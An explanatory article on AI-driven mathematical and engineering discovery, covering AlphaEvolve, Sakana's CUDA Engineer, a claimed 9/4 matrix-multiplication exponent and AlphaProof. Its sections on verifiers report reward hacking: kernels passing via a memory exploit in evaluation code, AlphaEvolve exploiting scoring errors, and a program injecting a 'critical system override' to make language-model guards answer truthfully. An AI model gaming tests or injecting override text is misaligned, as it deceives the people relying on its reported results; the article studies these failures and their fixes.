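Waksman reduced this to 46 in 1970, and Rosowski later found a 46-multiplication scheme that avoids the division by 2 in Waksman's. AlphaEvolve's scheme therefore offers no savings in multiplications to someone who only wants to multiply 4×4 matrices of ordinary numbers. But these methods depend on swapping the order of a multiplication. Winograd's identity produces y₂x₂ where the answer needs x₂y₂, and although the two are equal for numbers, they generally differ when the entries are matrix blocks. Novikov and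 colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that schemes with fewer than 49 multiplications exist but cannot be applied recursively to larger matrices.

In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaTensor system used reinforcement learning to find a scheme with 47 multiplications that works on blocks, but only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. For the rational, real and complex numbers, the best known scheme that worked on blocks still had 49.

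AlphaEvolve's scheme uses complex numbers, and Davis saw this as a serious weakness. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications, so he calculated that using the scheme on real matrices would take between 50 and 144 real multiplications, depending on how many of the 48 are complex. In June 2025 Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic resolved this objection by transforming the scheme into one that still has 48 multiplications but only rational weights. The new scheme works in any number system that allows division by 2.

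Methods without language models were also setting records at the time. Moosbauer and Poole had reached 93 multiplications for 5×5 matrices earlier in 2025, and AlphaEvolve only equalled that. Moosbauer and Poole used a flip graph search, which starts with a correct scheme and makes random changes that keep it correct, until two of its multiplications can be merged into one. In May 2025 Kauers and Wood used flip graphs to lower the counts for several sizes of rectangular matrices.

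AlphaEvolve found the first 4×4 matrix multiplication scheme that both uses fewer than 49 multiplications and works on blocks of ordinary numbers. People had searched for one for decades with specialised solvers, so a lack of earlier effort is unlikely to explain the result. But the scheme is not the fastest known way to multiply very large matrices. Davis pointed out that 48 multiplications give an exponent of 2.792, when theorists already had about 2.37. Bini and colleagues had reached 2.7799 in 1979.

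### More than 50 open problems

DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in analysis, combinatorics, number theory and geometry. The goal in each was to find a construction that scores as high or as low as possible. Starting from simple or random constructions, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction on about 75% of the problems and improved on it on about 20%.

On many of these problems, AlphaEvolve evolved search programs, each of which started from the best construction so far. Early programs tended to make large gains from a crude start, and later ones specialised in small adjustments. The final answer could therefore come from several programs run one after another.

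Many of the improvements were small. AlphaEvolve lowered the bound for Erdős's minimum overlap problem, a question about how evenly two sets of whole numbers can be spread out, from 0.380926 to 0.380924. The kissing problem is to fit as many spheres as possible around a central sphere of the same size, with all of them touching it and none overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve placed 593 spheres, one more than the previous record. At most 868 can fit, and Davis calculated that the extra sphere closed 0.36% of the gap between the previous record and that limit.

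Davis found the work behind the earlier record of 592 more interesting. One of the two papers that reached it was a 26-page study of geometric symmetries, with only one paragraph on the 11-dimensional case. A method like that can lead to results on other problems, whereas a list of 593 positions may not. He also complained that DeepMind had published only the problems where AlphaEvolve set a record, leaving out the failures and how much human time and computing were involved.

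The larger study that Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner published in November 2025 partly addressed this complaint. It covers 67 problems, including some where AlphaEvolve only matched the known answer or fell short. In some cases AlphaEvolve also generalized from examples by evolving a program that produced good constructions for every size of a problem instead of just one. Mathematicians can then study the general rule and try to prove it.

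### Could a simpler search have done as well?

In 2026 Berthold and colleagues took several of the geometric problems on which AlphaEvolve had set records, wrote them as ordinary optimisation problems, and gave them to two general-purpose solvers, FICO Xpress and SCIP. Without any special adjustment, the solvers reproduced AlphaEvolve's results and in several cases beat them. These solvers contain no language model, though people have to write the problem in a suitable form.

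Gideoni and colleagues tested simpler ways of using a language model in the same year. In one, they asked the model for many separate programs and kept the best, with no evolution. On mathematical bounds like AlphaEvolve's, such baselines matched or beat more elaborate evolutionary systems. But in DeepMind's own test on matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve did worse without evolution. Building on earlier programs probably helps most when a good program needs many changes that a model is unlikely to make all at once.

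AlphaEvolve beat the human records on these problems, but these comparisons make some of the records weaker evidence about the limits of human ability. A record in an obscure packing problem may have stood because few people had worked on it, and an existing commercial solver could have broken it.

### The exponent is exactly 9/4

The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the smallest exponent that any algorithm can reach or come arbitrarily close to. It is at least 2 because an algorithm has to produce all n² entries of the answer. Many researchers hoped it was exactly 2. Chris Umans of the California Institute of Technology told Quanta Magazine (2021), "I want the exponent to be two because it's beautiful."

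For about 40 years, every improvement to the upper bound on ω relied on the laser method, which turns the search for an algorithm into a large optimisation problem. Any valid solution proves an upper bound. In August 2026, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues lowered the bound from 2.371339 to 2.371177 (*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*). They reformulated the problem so that they could solve a version with about 7 million adjustable numbers instead of 25,000, and wrote a new optimiser for it. These steps produced about 60% of the gain, and AlphaEvolve's refinements to the optimiser produced the rest.

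Two months later, in October, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results that included a proof that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. This bound is 0.121 lower than Dupont and colleagues', an improvement about 750 times the one they had made in August. An unreleased internal model produced the release's manuscripts, according to the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the results. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, noted that the proof takes a completely different approach from the earlier bounds.

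The proof starts from a way to multiply two polynomials with fewer multiplications than the usual method. If one polynomial has p coefficients and the other has q, multiplying every pair of coefficients takes pq multiplications. The product has only p + q − 1 coefficients, so a computer can work them out from the product's values at p + q − 1 points, with one multiplication for each point.

OpenAI's proof contains a way to get three smaller polynomial products out of one larger one. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, extended this trick and used it to build an explicit algorithm. Suppose the task is to multiply a polynomial A by each of P₁, P₂, …, P_{c+1}. Pass's method works like this:

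1. For each j from 1 to c, multiply A by Pⱼ − zPⱼ₊₁, where the factor z moves every coefficient up by one place.
2. Shift the c results by 0, 1, 2, … places and add them. Neighbouring terms cancel, leaving only AP₁ − zᶜAP_{c+1}.
3. If c is large enough, these two products do not overlap. The computer can read off AP₁ and then work out the other products one after another.
4. There is a gap of zeros between the two products. With a small change to the inputs, part of another product, AQ, fits into the gap. The change involves a symbol ε, which a standard technique removes at the end.

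The method has produced c + 2 outputs from c multiplications, but one of the factors in each multiplication is slightly longer than before. Pass repeated the step in many variables, so that the gain and the cost both built up, and converted the result into a block scheme like Strassen's. For each c, it comes as close as desired to the exponent

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

With c = 10 the exponent is about 2.367, which is already lower than any bound from the laser method. With c = 100 it is about 2.261. As c grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, and the exponent approaches 9/4.

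OpenAI proved the bound for complex numbers without constructing the algorithms. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) soon extended the bound to every field, meaning every number system that allows division by anything except 0. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) simplified the argument further. The algorithms are impractical because the matrices would have to be enormous before the savings outweighed the overhead.

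Amanov and colleagues also proved that no combination of the ingredients in the October proof can give a bound below 9/4. In November, OpenAI published a proof that no method can, so ω is exactly 9/4. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) found this lower bound more shocking than the value itself. He had never expected proving any lower bound above 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the most famous problem in computer science.

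*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines the argument, a proof by contradiction. The proof assumes that some algorithm has an exponent below 9/4 and uses that algorithm to repeatedly shrink networks that test whether all the items in a list are different. Another part of the proof shows that such networks cannot be smaller than a certain size, so the algorithm cannot exist.

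OpenAI also published a formal proof in Lean that ω equals 9/4 over every field. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an independent rebuild of the proof's 257,771 lines of code, which passed two separate checkers. The Lean proof covers the exponent but not the written proof's additional bound for matrices of each size.

The 48-multiplication scheme and the 9/4 theorem are different kinds of advance. AlphaEvolve found one better construction by improving a score, and the scheme did not change the best known value of ω. OpenAI's upper bound introduced a new method that mathematicians could analyze and extend. The lower bound covers every possible algorithm, so AlphaEvolve's search for individual constructions could not have proved it.

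The written proof shows that multiplying n×n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For 4×4 matrices this lower bound is only 12, so the theorem leaves open whether they can be multiplied with fewer than 48 multiplications.

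## AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule, and verifiers that can be fooled

Anyone can check AlphaEvolve's matrix schemes exactly, but few engineering problems allow an exact check. When Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve on Google's data centres and chips, the verifier measured how well each program did on a set of examples, so a high score was not a proof.

### Matching jobs to machines

A scheduler called Borg decides which machine in Google's data centres runs each job. Every job needs processor capacity and memory. A machine that has run out of one cannot take more jobs, and engineers call what it has left of the other stranded. The problem resembles the bin packing that FunSearch worked on, except that each object has two sizes.

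Borg first finds the machines that can run a job. A short function then scores each of them, and Borg picks the highest score, subject to some other objectives. Novikov and colleagues had AlphaEvolve rewrite this function, starting from the version already in use. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m the share of its free memory. The new score is

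−(c + m + c/m + m/c).

The sum c/m + m/c is lowest when c and m are equal, and it grows as they move apart. The rule therefore favours machines whose free capacity has the same proportions as the job. The other two terms favour machines with more room, which is the opposite of the best-fit rule in bin packing. For example, suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 GB of memory:

| Machine | Free cores | Free memory | c | m | Score |
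|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3 |
| B | 4 | 64 GB | 0.5 | 0.125 | −4.875 |
| C | 8 | 32 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.5 |

The rule ranks C first and B last. Machine B already has a lot of memory for its four free cores, and this job would leave it with 56 GB for only two cores.

The verifier was a simulator that used past snapshots of the jobs and machines in Google's data centres. The new scheduling rule then beat the existing one on recent data that the search had not used, and Google introduced it across its data centres. Measurements after the change agreed with the simulator. On average, the rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity.

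The measurements from live data centres are the best evidence because they would have exposed a flaw in the simulator, but they come only from Google. Davis thought AlphaEvolve's engineering gains seemed impressive but that Google had published too little for him to judge them in depth.

The risk was also limited because the rule only ranks machines that can run the job. A bad rule could waste capacity, but it could not send a job to a machine too small for it.

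The engineers could instead have trained a neural network with deep reinforcement learning to choose the machines. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve's rule performed better and was easier to understand, predict, debug and deploy. An engineer can work out by hand why the rule ranks C above B, which is rarely possible with a neural network.

### Faster kernels and a simpler circuit

AlphaEvolve also worked on kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on a chip. These are unrelated to the kernel in Lean.

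| Task | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing up matrix multiplications for training Gemini | A rule written by Google's experts | 23% faster on average |
| Attention kernel for running a language model | Code already optimised by a compiler | 32% faster |
| Preparing that kernel's inputs and handling its outputs | The same compiler's code | 15% faster |
| Arithmetic circuit in a TPU, Google's AI chip | A highly optimised design | Unnecessary bits removed |

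The first kernel multiplies large matrices by cutting them into tiles. The best tile size depends on the matrices' shapes and on details of the chip. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for choosing the size, and the verifier timed it on real chips. The team collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users, used half in the search and kept the other half for the final test. The rule could not make the answers wrong, because it changed only the tile sizes. It reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%, which implies that this kernel took roughly a twentieth of that time. The work took days, compared with months for engineers.

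Attention is the operation a language model uses to relate the tokens in a text to one another. AlphaEvolve edited the code for this operation directly, so it could have introduced errors. During the search, the verifier compared each new version with the original on random inputs. This test can miss a fault that appears only on rare inputs, so human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input.

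Google's chip designers checked the simplified circuit and included it in an upcoming TPU. But the software that turns such designs into physical circuits had independently made the same simplification, so the chip would probably have had it anyway.

### What counts as beating people

Many people had looked for a better way to multiply 4×4 matrices, a problem open to anyone, but only Google's staff could try to improve Borg's rule for scheduling Google's jobs. AlphaEvolve therefore only had to beat the rule those engineers had found time to write. It did so with a formula of four simple terms that an engineer could have thought of, so the result is little evidence about the limits of human ability.

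The 23% gain for the matrix kernel is over the experts' rule. A fairer comparison is with autotuning, an older automatic method that tries many tile sizes for one shape and keeps the fastest, but Novikov and colleagues don't give one. A general rule is more convenient than autotuning, which has to run again for each new shape.

Google released AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers on July 9, 2026. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) collects statements from organisations that had used it before the release. FM Logistic reported a 10.4% improvement in its warehouse routes over an already optimised system. Klarna, a payments company, reported doubling the speed of a large machine-learning pipeline after AlphaEvolve had tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks. Google chose to publish these customer stories,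 and they give little detail about the baselines.

The statements from research groups are more cautious or harder to interpret. Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran AlphaEvolve on its Frontier supercomputer to improve scientific kernels and called the work "an encouraging first step", but gave no figure for the speed-up. A group at Old Dominion University reported that AlphaEvolve had rediscovered the Kannisto model, a 1990s formula for death rates in old age, "with no prior knowledge of that literature". Even if the group didn't supply the formula, Gemini had probably seen it in training. Hametner and Solymosi's result on solution-free sets is better evidence of what outside users can do, because it was new and anyone can check the 15 points that AlphaEvolve found.

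### Sakana's CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 Sakana AI, a Japanese company, announced the AI CUDA Engineer. It used language models to translate code from PyTorch, a machine-learning library, into kernels for Nvidia's chips, and then improved the kernels by evolutionary search. Sakana claimed that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch. Lange's technical report, *The AI CUDA Engineer*, called the archive of kernels "verified".

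According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user then examined some of the kernels and found that the system had cheated the test. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, Sakana acknowledged that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let some kernels avoid the check for correctness.

Memory could be a weak point in a test of a new kernel. The test typically runs the original code, runs the new kernel and compares their answers. If the original's answer is still in memory, a kernel that calculates nothing might return it and pass almost instantly.

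*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a revised study that Sakana published that September, describes faults in KernelBench, a standard collection of 250 tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had found problems in about 40 of them. Some of the original programs were needlessly slow, so they were easy to beat. In other tasks the output barely changed when the random inputs did, so a kernel could pass without processing its input properly. Some correct answers were also smaller than the error the test allowed. If an answer is 0.000001 and the test accepts errors up to 0.00001, a kernel that always returns zero will pass.

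Lange and colleagues ran a new version of their system on 200 of the tasks, and its kernels averaged 3.13 times the speed of PyTorch, or 1.49 times when the flawed tasks were left out. Some of the cheating kernels had shown speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. The team then built a more robust benchmark, which tests kernels from several starting states and on several kinds of input, and times them in more than one way. On individual operations in this benchmark, the best kernels were up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch. The system did improve kernels, but by far less than Sakana had first claimed.

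The original archive of about 30,000 kernels still needs screening. For a comparison, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) started with the fastest kernel listed as correct for each problem, and rejected it in favor of the next fastest if it gamed the test or merely called PyTorch's own functions.

### Loopholes in mathematical scoring

Mathematical verifiers can have loopholes too. Tao wrote in *math discovery at scale*, a blog post about the study with Georgiev, that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good at locating" exploits in the team's verification code.

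The first problem Georgiev and colleagues tried involved the area under a curve, which their program estimated numerically. Such estimates use a limited number of sample points, and a jagged curve can behave differently between them. AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing highly irregular functions that received impossibly high scores. On similar problems, the team allowed only step functions, which stay flat over intervals of fixed width, and AlphaEvolve found real improvements.

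In another problem, the researchers made a geometric mistake in the score. The question was how few triangles a large graph can have when a given share of its pairs of points are joined. AlphaEvolve proposed 100 graphs, and the verifier plotted each as a point, with the share of joined pairs on the horizontal axis and the share of triangles on the vertical axis. The score was the area under straight lines connecting the points, and smaller was better. But parts of the curve of true minimums bulge upwards, so a straight line between two points on it can pass underneath, through combinations that no graph can have. AlphaEvolve placed its points to cut off as much of the bulges as possible, and its area came out smaller than the area under the true curve. The team soon noticed the mistake because mathematicians already knew the curve, but on an open problem the score could have looked like a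 new record.

The team replaced the straight lines with limits that hold for every graph. Removing edges from a graph cannot create triangles, and adding edges raises the share of triangles by at most three times the increase in the share of joined pairs. With these limits, the score could never fall below the true minimum, and the search converged on the correct curve.

Some of the stranger exploits appeared when the test contained a language model. In one puzzle, a program asks two yes-or-no questions of three guards and then opens one of three doors. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and the third tells the truth only about what is behind one particular door. AlphaEvolve found a strategy that should have won the top prize of $110 every time, but it averaged only $83 because cheap language models played the guards and misunderstood its complicated questions. Clearer wording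 raised the average to $94. AlphaEvolve's model then proposed to "attack the framework of the simulation itself". The final program told the guards that a "critical system override" required them all to answer truthfully. Even the liar complied, so the program won $110 every time without having to solve the puzzle.

In each of these cases, the search found a loophole that the test's designers had missed, so a result can go beyond what the designers knew without being useful.

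### Why searches find flaws, and what helps

Researchers call this behaviour reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* defines it as improving an easily computed substitute measure without improving the true objective, or even while harming it. Repeated guessing can find rare flaws in the verifier as well as rare solutions. If 1 candidate in 100,000 exploits a flaw, a search that tests a million will almost certainly find one. If the exploit scores higher than legitimate solutions, the search keeps it and builds on it.

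Exact arithmetic avoids rounding errors. In a problem about points lying on lines, Georgiev and colleagues used only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes, so the program could decide every case exactly. But some arrangements of points and lines cannot be drawn this way, so the search could not find them.

Where exact calculation is impractical, a verifier can use a conservative bound. In a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, the aim is to find the largest object that fits through a corridor with two turns. The team estimated the volume of AlphaEvolve's object at 1.84. They claimed only that it was at least 1.81, because they counted only the parts that certainly stayed inside the corridor. This was still larger than the largest earlier candidate, which had an estimated volume of 1.77.

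Other repairs each close one loophole. In one problem, the goal is to find a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. Corners squeezed very close together can fool a verifier that accepts nearly equal distances, so the team made the penalty for unequal distances much larger when the polygon had a very short side. AlphaEvolve then found a polygon in which every corner had three such corners, but not one with four.

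Held-out tests, like the ones Google used for its scheduling and tiling rules, catch programs that work only on the examples used in the search. They may not catch a flaw in the testing code, because the new examples go through the same code. In *EvilGenie*, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents easy opportunities to cheat, such as test files they could edit. Held-out tests improved the detection of cheating very little, while a language model that read the code was highly effective in clear cases. But a program that can persuade the guards in a puzzle not to lie might also persuade such a model to approve it.

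## AlphaProof: learning to prove theorems from a proof checker

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve used their verifiers only to choose among programs. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, also trained on every proof that its verifier, Lean, accepted. The company announced AlphaProof in July 2024 in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). The olympiad is a yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) published the full method sixteen months later in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*.

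### Proof steps as moves in a game

People usually write Lean proofs as a series of short commands called tactics. This small theorem states that "P and Q" implies "Q and P":

```
theorem swap_and : ∀ P Q : Prop, P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P := by
  intro P Q h
  constructor
  · exact h.2
  · exact h.1
```

The first line is the statement, and the rest is the proof. After the tactic `intro P Q h`, Lean displays what the proof may now assume, followed by the goal:

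```
P Q : Prop
h : P ∧ Q
⊢ Q ∧ P
```

The next tactic, `constructor`, splits this goal into two smaller ones, Q and P. Each `exact` then proves one of them using the matching half of the assumption h.

AlphaProof treats theorem proving as a one-player game. The goal Lean displays is the position, and a tactic is a move. The game ends when Lean accepts a complete proof or disproof, or when the allotted computation runs out. The score is calculated without human opinion. Each tactic subtracts one point, so shorter proofs score better. If a proof splits into branches, only the longest branch counts. Dividing ten steps into five and five therefore loses five points, while nine and one loses nine, which encourages AlphaProof to split problems evenly.

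The game has no fixed list of moves, because a tactic can contain any expression. For example, a good move when proving that some prime is larger than n is `let p := minFac (n! + 1)`, which gives the name p to the smallest prime factor of n! + 1. That factor must be larger than n, because dividing n! + 1 by any whole number from 2 to n leaves a remainder of 1. A program that only rearranged the symbols already in the goal would never produce this move.

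### The tree search

A neural network with 3 billion parameters, small for a language model, takes the goal as input, suggests tactics, and estimates how many steps remain. A search program uses both outputs to build a tree with the original theorem at the root and a new goal at the end of each tactic. On each pass, the program follows one path down the tree to a goal it has not explored, gets tactics from the network, and runs them in Lean. It discards those that fail and uses the network's estimate to update every step on the path.

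At each fork, the program takes the tactic with the highest value of

γ^(T−1) + c × p × √N / (n + 1).

T is the estimated number of steps left and γ is a number below 1, so the first term is larger when a proof seems near. In the second term, p is the network's probability for the tactic, N is the number of times the search has tried any tactic from this goal, and n is the number of times it has tried this one. The factor c sets how much the search explores.

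Suppose the search has tried tactics from a goal 100 times, including 80 tries of a tactic with probability 0.6 and four of a tactic with probability 0.1. The second term is then about 0.07c for the first tactic and 0.2c for the other, so the search will try the less likely tactic next unless the more likely one looks clearly closer to a proof.

When a goal has split into several parts, the program works on the part that looks hardest, because every part needs a proof and proving the others is useless if one can't be proved. Unlike a chess player, the program never has to commit to a move, and it can return to any earlier goal until its budget runs out.

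### From human proofs to its own

The network first learned by imitation. The team trained it to predict about 300 billion tokens of public code and mathematical text, with all Lean code removed, going over them roughly 50 times. They then trained it on about 300,000 examples from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, each pairing a goal with the tactic a person had used on it. This taught the network to write Lean and to guess how long a proof would be.

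To improve further, AlphaProof needed problems to practise on, but people had translated only a tiny fraction of the world's mathematics problems into Lean. Experts translated about 2,500 by hand, and the team trained a Gemini model on them to translate more. The team then trained this translator further on problems that already had a trusted Lean version. A quick version of AlphaProof tried to prove that each new translation was equivalent to the trusted one, and the translations it proved equivalent became further training examples. The translator eventually turned about 1 million problems into 80 million Lean statements, with multiple versions of each problem.

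Many of the translations were wrong. On 50 representative olympiad problems, the translator's single answer was right 60% of the time overall and only 33% of the time in combinatorics. These errors matter less in training than they would in a test, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. AlphaProof was randomly told to do one or the other for each statement, and it quickly resolved many of the faulty ones.

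During the main reinforcement learning phase, a scheduling program favoured problems that AlphaProof had not tried or could solve only some of the time, and it allowed more search after failures. When the search found a proof or disproof, each step became a training example. Failed attempts were discarded. In training, 90% of the examples came from AlphaProof's own proofs and disproofs and 10% came from Mathlib.

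The network was still learning to predict the next tactic, as it had when it imitated people, but most of the proofs now came from its own searches. A long search can find a proof that the network would rarely write without search, and training on that proof makes those steps more likely next time. By the end of training, AlphaProof solved about 30% of past olympiad problems with 300 passes of the search, a rate that earlier versions could not reach with far more passes. Researchers disagree about whether such training gives a model new abilities or makes rare successes common.

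The main phase took about 80,000 TPU days (a TPU day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day). Translating the problems took another 100,000.

### Training for a single problem

Searching longer eventually stops helping much, so for the hardest problems AlphaProof trains again on variants of the target problem. Gemini writes the variants after seeing examples from a set of 791 pairs, each made up of a problem and a variant. It may simplify or generalise the target, propose a lemma, or look for an analogy. It then writes more variants based on the promising ones, for up to 15 rounds, until there are hundreds of thousands. A copy of AlphaProof trains on the variants and the target together, using the usual training loop. Hubert and colleagues compare this to Pólya's advice to students to work on a related, often easier, problem first.

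Google DeepMind tested AlphaProof on three sets of problems that experts had translated into Lean. The miniF2F set comes from high-school competitions, formal-imo contains 258 past olympiad problems, none of them in geometry, and its test portion of PutnamBench has 189 problems from a difficult American undergraduate contest.

| System and computing per problem | miniF2F | formal-imo | PutnamBench |
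|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, the best earlier result | 88.9% | – | 5.3% |
| AlphaProof, 2 TPU minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| AlphaProof, 12 TPU hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| With training on variants, 50 TPU days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| With training on variants, 500 TPU days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The last gains took more compute than the entire main training phase, about 129,000 TPU days for 258 olympiad problems at 500 TPU days each. Even with that much compute, AlphaProof solved only 20.3% of the combinatorics problems, compared with 75.7% of the number theory problems and 72.6% of the algebra problems.

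The scores in the miniF2F column are only roughly comparable, because the DeepMind team corrected the problems and other systems may have run on different versions. Some of the original statements were false, and others had contradictory assumptions, from which any conclusion follows. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes an audit by Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh that also found systematic differences between the set's Lean statements and the natural-language problems.

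These scores are now out of date. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Seed-Prover 1.5 solved eleven of the twelve problems in the 2025 Putnam contest, and that AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all twelve. Those problems are not in AlphaProof's test set, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but contests of this kind no longer distinguish between the best provers.

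### The 2024 olympiad

The team stopped the main training before the 2024 problems came out. Experts then translated the five problems outside geometry into Lean by hand.

| Problem | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | Solved by AlphaProof |
| 2 | Number theory | Solved by AlphaProof |
| 3 | Combinatorics | Unsolved |
| 4 | Geometry | Solved by AlphaGeometry 2 |
| 5 | Combinatorics | Unsolved |
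| 6 | Algebra | Solved by AlphaProof |

Each of AlphaProof's three solutions took two to three days of training on variants. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

Problem 6, the hardest of the contest, concerns functions f that take rational numbers to rational numbers. For every x and y, at least one of two equations must hold: f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y, or f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y). The task is to find the largest number of different values that f(r) + f(−r) can take for such a function. The answer is 2. One function that gives two values is f(x) = 2⌊x⌋ − x, where ⌊x⌋ is x rounded down to a whole number. For this function, the sum is 0 when r is whole and −2 otherwise. A solver has to find such an example and prove that no function meeting the condition gives more than two values. Only five of the 609 contestants solved the problem.

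AlphaProof needs a definite statement to prove, so it could not directly answer a question like "what is the largest number?" For these problems, Gemini 1.5 Pro produced 500 candidate answers, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each one. It eliminated 99% of the wrong candidates for Problem 1 and 98% for Problem 2, but only 7% for Problem 6.

The team used a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, because Mathlib lacked much of the geometry needed even to state many olympiad questions. AlphaGeometry 2 pairs a symbolic engine that works out geometric consequences with a language model that the developers trained from scratch on synthetic data. For Problem 4, the system added a point E to the diagram so that angle AEB was a right angle, which created the similar triangles the proof needed. It solved the problem within 19 seconds of receiving it in formal language.

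Fields medalist Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, chair of the committee that selected the problems, marked the solutions. They gave all four full marks, for a total of 28 points out of 42. A gold medal required 29 points, which 58 contestants reached. Gowers called the program's ability to find a non-obvious construction "very impressive, and well beyond what I thought was state of the art".

The hand translation probably made little difference to the score, because in a side experiment the automatic translator also produced correct versions of Problems 1, 2 and 6, the three that AlphaProof solved. The extra time is a more serious problem for the comparison with students, although by the 2025 olympiad other AI systems had reached gold-medal scores within the contest's time limits.

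None of these results was new mathematics, because olympiad organisers choose problems that already have solutions. The 2024 contest is good evidence that AlphaProof was not repeating answers from its training, since the problems were unpublished when that training stopped. The scores on older olympiads are weaker evidence, because the pretraining text may have contained solutions in ordinary language.

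### How much came from people

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, started from the rules and learned by playing against itself, without any human games. AlphaProof used AlphaZero's search and training loop but relied far more on human work. It needed human mathematics and code for pretraining, Mathlib for its first proofs, and about a million human problems for practice.

A chess program can generate its own practice by playing itself, because every game starts from the same position and its opponent is always equally strong. Theorem proving has no standard starting position and no opponent, so AlphaProof relied on human problems and a scheduler that kept the difficulty suitable. Training on variants is a partial substitute for self-play, but the variants come from Gemini, which learned from human text.

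However, people supplied few of the proofs. The translator handled problem statements, sometimes with a plausible final answer, and AlphaProof had to find the proofs itself. By Silver and Sutton's figures, it generated about a thousand proofs for every human proof it started with. That ratio does not measure how much AlphaProof depended on human work, since one idea from pretraining may matter more than many routine proofs.

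AlphaZero became stronger than any human player, but AlphaProof, after learning mostly from its own proofs, still scored below 58 teenage contestants in 2024. A training signal that does not depend on human ability removes one reason a system might stop at the human level, but it does not guarantee that the system will get that far.

### Open problems and AlphaProof Nexus

In 2025, Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaProof to write a Lean proof about one of AlphaEvolve's constructions. In May 2026, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues) presented AlphaProof Nexus and a much larger test on open problems.

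In Nexus, a general language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, directs the work and can call on AlphaProof. Gemini writes an outline of a proof in Lean, with the placeholder `sorry` wherever a step is missing. AlphaProof tries to fill each gap and returns a proof, a disproof or a report of failure. Nexus's evolutionary search needs a way to score unfinished outlines, so a cheaper Gemini model compares them, and Nexus ranks them much as chess federations rank players. *OEIS Open* (2026) adds that all the outlines share a store of AlphaProof's verdicts, which avoids repeated work. The rankings rest on a model's judgement and could be wrong, but they only steer the search, and Lean still has to accept the finished proof.

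One of the problems, open since 1996, concerns sums of two numbers, the first with only 0s and 1s as digits in base 3 and the second with only 0s and 1s in base 4. The question is whether the share of such sums among the whole numbers up to N stays above some positive level as N grows.

It does not. The proof uses near-coincidences between powers of 3 and powers of 4, such as 243 and 256. The largest number of the first kind below 243 is 121, and the largest of the second kind below 256 is 85. These add up to 206, and any sum that uses a larger number is at least 243, so no number from 207 to 242 is a sum of this kind. The full proof repeats this argument with closer coincidences to push the share towards zero.

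In an example run that Tsoukalas and colleagues describe, AlphaProof proved three preliminary lemmas but failed on the main claim. Gemini assessed the claim as too large and split it into three parts: the powers come close together, a gap appears when they do, and the conclusion follows. AlphaProof then proved all three in less than three minutes.

Nexus had earlier proved a different version of this result, because the original question used only the word "density", which has several meanings. People corrected the Lean statement to "lower density", and Nexus proved that version too. Nexus also solved a problem on Ben Green's list for real-valued functions, but Green explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. A numerical search then suggested a counterexample to the intended version, the researchers translated it into Lean, and Nexus proved that it worked.

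Altogether, Nexus solved 9 of 353 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, taken from the *Formal Conjectures* (2026) collection. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. To check the automatic translation of these conjectures, Nexus first had to prove that each formal definition gave the right opening terms.

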